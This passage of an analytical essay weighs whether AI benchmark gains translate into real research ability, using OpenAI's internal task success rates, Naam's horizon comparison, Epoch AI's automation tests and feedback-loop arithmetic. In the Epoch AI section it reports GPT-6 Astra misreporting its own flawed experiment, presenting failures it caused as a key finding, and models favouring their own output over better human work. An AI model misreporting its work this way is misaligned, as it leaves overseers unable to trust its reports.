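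Neither series separates discoveries made with AI's help from those that a larger or luckier human team would have made. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have to run an experiment, such as giving randomly chosen teams its newest internal model some months before other teams and comparing how much compute each team's discoveries save. With enough teams, the experiment should detect even an uplift of 3, and would easily distinguish it from one of 12. It would delay some research that the company considers urgent, and the comparison would be less clear because teams share discoveries.

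METR has already seen some of the evidence, in Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress and its analyses of how much AI speeds up research. METR could ask Anthropic for permission to publish the date when algorithmic progress sped up, and whether the speed-up was in pretraining, reinforcement learning or both, even if the underlying numbers stay private.

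## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real research work

The feedback loop depends on how well AI does research, not on its benchmark scores. If most of a year's gain in the index comes from well-defined tasks that software can score, research will speed up less than one would expect from the index. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often AI agents complete work assigned by the companies' own researchers, which is closer to a measure of research ability.

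### Success on OpenAI's own tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) evaluates coding agents on the tasks that members of the company's research organisation give them in ordinary work. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI excludes tasks whose outcome is uncertain and groups the rest by the estimated time a person would need. METR instead gives every model the same tasks and has timed people on many of them.

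In November OpenAI updated the method and published new figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The table gives figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) for the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
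| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Counting only unaided successes understates how much agents help. According to the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. If 15 minutes of guidance lets an agent finish a six-hour task, the researcher still saves most of a day.

The improvement is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If these were the only two types of task, and monitoring grew from a fifth of the total to half, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% with no improvement in the agents.

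The bias could also go the other way. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which are probably harder even within the same time band. The company could separate the two effects by keeping a fixed sample of old tasks and running each new model on it.

### Two horizons from the same data

Fitting METR's S-curve to these success rates gives rough time horizons. The calculation below is only illustrative, because it fits each month's curve to two points and assigns all tasks in a band the same length, the band's geometric midpoint (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

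| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent figure of 3.6 months, but the 80% horizon hardly grows. Success rates improved proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. With a flatter curve, the success rate reaches 80% only on tasks much shorter than those at the 50% horizon.

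The 80% figure is also much less certain, because it is far shorter than any task in the table. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would change by only about eight minutes.

### Naam's comparison

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts a model's ECI score into the horizon that METR would be expected to measure at 80% success, and compares this with the 80% horizon on the company's own tasks. For matched models, the converted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The ratios for the original *AI 2027* scenario are higher, at 111 and 114.

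Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes from the rough fit above.

If the matched comparison uses the same internal figures, its converted horizons are between 6 and 7 hours, which is reasonable. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 161 on the ECI. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, and 5 points correspond to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so Astra's horizon should be a little over 6 hours.

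The figure of 26.7 hours is harder to justify, because at the same conversion rate it corresponds to a score of about 176, ten points above the score of GPT-6 Astra, which led the index in September. The ratios of 33 and 41 therefore deserve more weight than those of 133 and 177.

Naam concludes that the popular charts mislead about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend predicts, so the gap between the measured and predicted horizons is widening. His criticism applies more to *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, than to the AI Futures Project's current forecasts, several of which no longer rely on time horizons.

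Naam's comparison casts doubt on whether another five index points will double the length of the real research tasks AI can complete. It is not evidence against the index's straight line, because the exponential appears only after someone converts index points into hours.

### Objections to the comparison

Naam discusses three objections: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible.

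The ECI covers many fields, so a model that is unusually good at mathematics could have a misleadingly high score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, compared with 166 overall. Using the software score would shorten the converted horizon by about a quarter and reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to 25. The gap would disappear only if the score were 25 points too high, which is equivalent to almost two years of progress. The choice of benchmarks is unlikely to cause an error that large.

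Anthropic's lead can't explain the gap either, because Naam compares OpenAI's and Google's models with their own scores. The lead matters more for the forecasts, since a feedback loop could start at one company while its rivals lagged behind. On software benchmarks, Lee puts Claude Fable 5.1 only 3 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to a horizon about 1.5 times as long.

Staff reports suggest a much bigger difference. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If 40% is the most they would give up, 60% of the team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift factor of about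 12. The two groups answered different questions, and the OpenAI trade was hypothetical, so the gap probably reflects the difference in questions as much as any difference between the companies.

Anthropic's finding that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates. The 26% covers all of the company's research and development, weighted by human working time, while OpenAI's rates cover only the tasks that people chose to delegate. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. Naam wants Anthropic to release data as detailed as OpenAI's, and criticises the company's redactions from METR's assessment.

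Impossible tasks could have a surprisingly large effect. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it can't access, or to reproduce a result that arose by chance. If a share q of tasks at every length is impossible, the measured success rate is (1 − q) times the rate on the possible tasks. An agent must then succeed at 0.8/(1 − q) of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. The table uses a slope of 0.86, from the earlier example of METR's curve.

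| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon looks too short by a factor of | 50% horizon looks too short by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 33 | 1.7 |
| 20% | no 80% horizon exists | 1.8 |

If 19% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, that alone would produce Naam's ratio of 33. Nobody outside the company knows the real share, but an 80% horizon is unreliable if nobody has checked that the tasks are possible.

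The objection is much weaker at 50% success. METR's 50% horizons are usually about five times its 80% horizons, so a converted 80% horizon of 6.6 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 33 hours. That is about 15 times the 2 hours 13 minutes from OpenAI's October data, and impossible tasks would explain less than a factor of two of that gap.

The two sets of hours may also measure different things. METR's times are for newcomers to a project. On METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know its systems, a 12-minute task could take a newcomer between one and four hours. Naam's ratio would then fall from 33 to between 2 and 7.

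Familiarity and impossible tasks could together explain most or all of the gap. But if their effects stay the same over time, they shorten every internal horizon by the same factor and don't slow the horizon's growth. The evidence that the gap is widening therefore matters more to the argument about growth than the gap's size does, though that evidence is also more sensitive to changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

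### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by choosing the tasks itself and having people grade the results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Each task has a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to an AI.

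In October Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Both did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a mistake in its experimental design.

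A second round of tests in November covered newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the ECI, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2. Models with similar ECI scores can evidently differ a lot in how useful they are at Epoch AI.

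On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's success rates, which come from an AI classifier. If the classifier overrates the work of other AI systems, the true internal horizons are even shorter than Naam's figures.

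OpenAI's researchers have similar complaints about their agents' judgement, though they also see signs of improvement. According to The Rundown AI, they said that the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay better than agents at coming up with ideas.

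A score of 65% does not mean that AI has automated 65% of the work, because someone still has to find and correct the mistakes. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently. At 65% per requirement, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time, compared with 14% at 82% and 60% at 95%. Steady improvement on the requirements can therefore bring almost no automation for a long time and then a lot of it quickly. Epoch AI's staff already partly automate one simple task, making a chart, which Epoch removed from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

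AI performance on paid freelance work shows a similar rise from a low level. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human evaluators judge an AI agent's work on a real freelance project to be at least as good as that of the professional who was paid for it. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.5% for the best agent when the test was launched. The newer models also had better scaffolds, and the projects are in fields such as architecture and video, not AI research. Still, these results make it less likely that recent gains are confined to benchmarks.

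### What the gap would do to the growth curve

If H is the horizon on benchmark tasks and G is the gap, the horizon on real research tasks is H/G. Its growth rate is the growth rate of H minus the growth rate of G, so the shape of its growth depends on how the gap changes.

The table starts with a real 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a gap of 33, and assumes that the benchmark horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. All the figures are illustrative.

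| The gap | Doubling time of the real horizon | Real horizon after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 2.8 months | about 1,600 hours |
| Stays constant | 3.6 months | about 200 hours |
| Doubles every year | 5.1 months | about 26 hours |
| Grows as fast as the benchmark horizon | no growth | 12 minutes |

If the gap between benchmarks and real research tasks stays constant at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, progress on real tasks would follow the benchmark trend about 18 months late. On the ECI, this would lower the line by about 25 points without changing its slope.

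If the gap grows at a constant percentage rate, the real horizon still grows exponentially, but more slowly. The equivalent slope on the index is about 5 points a year lower for each time the gap doubles in a year. OpenAI's 50% horizons are close to this case, since a doubling time of five months would make the gap double about every 13 months. Its 80% horizons are closer to the bottom row. Both comparisons cover only seven months, so a change in the mix of tasks could explain much of the difference.

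If the gap shrank, real research ability would grow faster than benchmark scores suggest. This could happen if developers found a way to train judgement as effectively as they now train coding. The extra growth would stop once the gap closed. Closing a 33-fold gap over three years would add five doublings to the ten from the benchmark trend. After that, the doubling time would return to 3.6 months, unless better research had also sped up the benchmark trend.

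The gap affects the feedback loop in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues based their figure of 9% per ECI point on how much AI was helping engineers in practice, so it already reflects a gap between benchmarks and real work. Adjusting it for Naam's 33-fold gap would count the same shortfall twice. Only a change in the gap would alter the estimate. If the gap widens, each further point adds less than 9%, which is even further below the 15% the loop needs to sustain itself. If the gap narrows quickly enough, the loop could cross that threshold even while the index keeps rising in a straight line.
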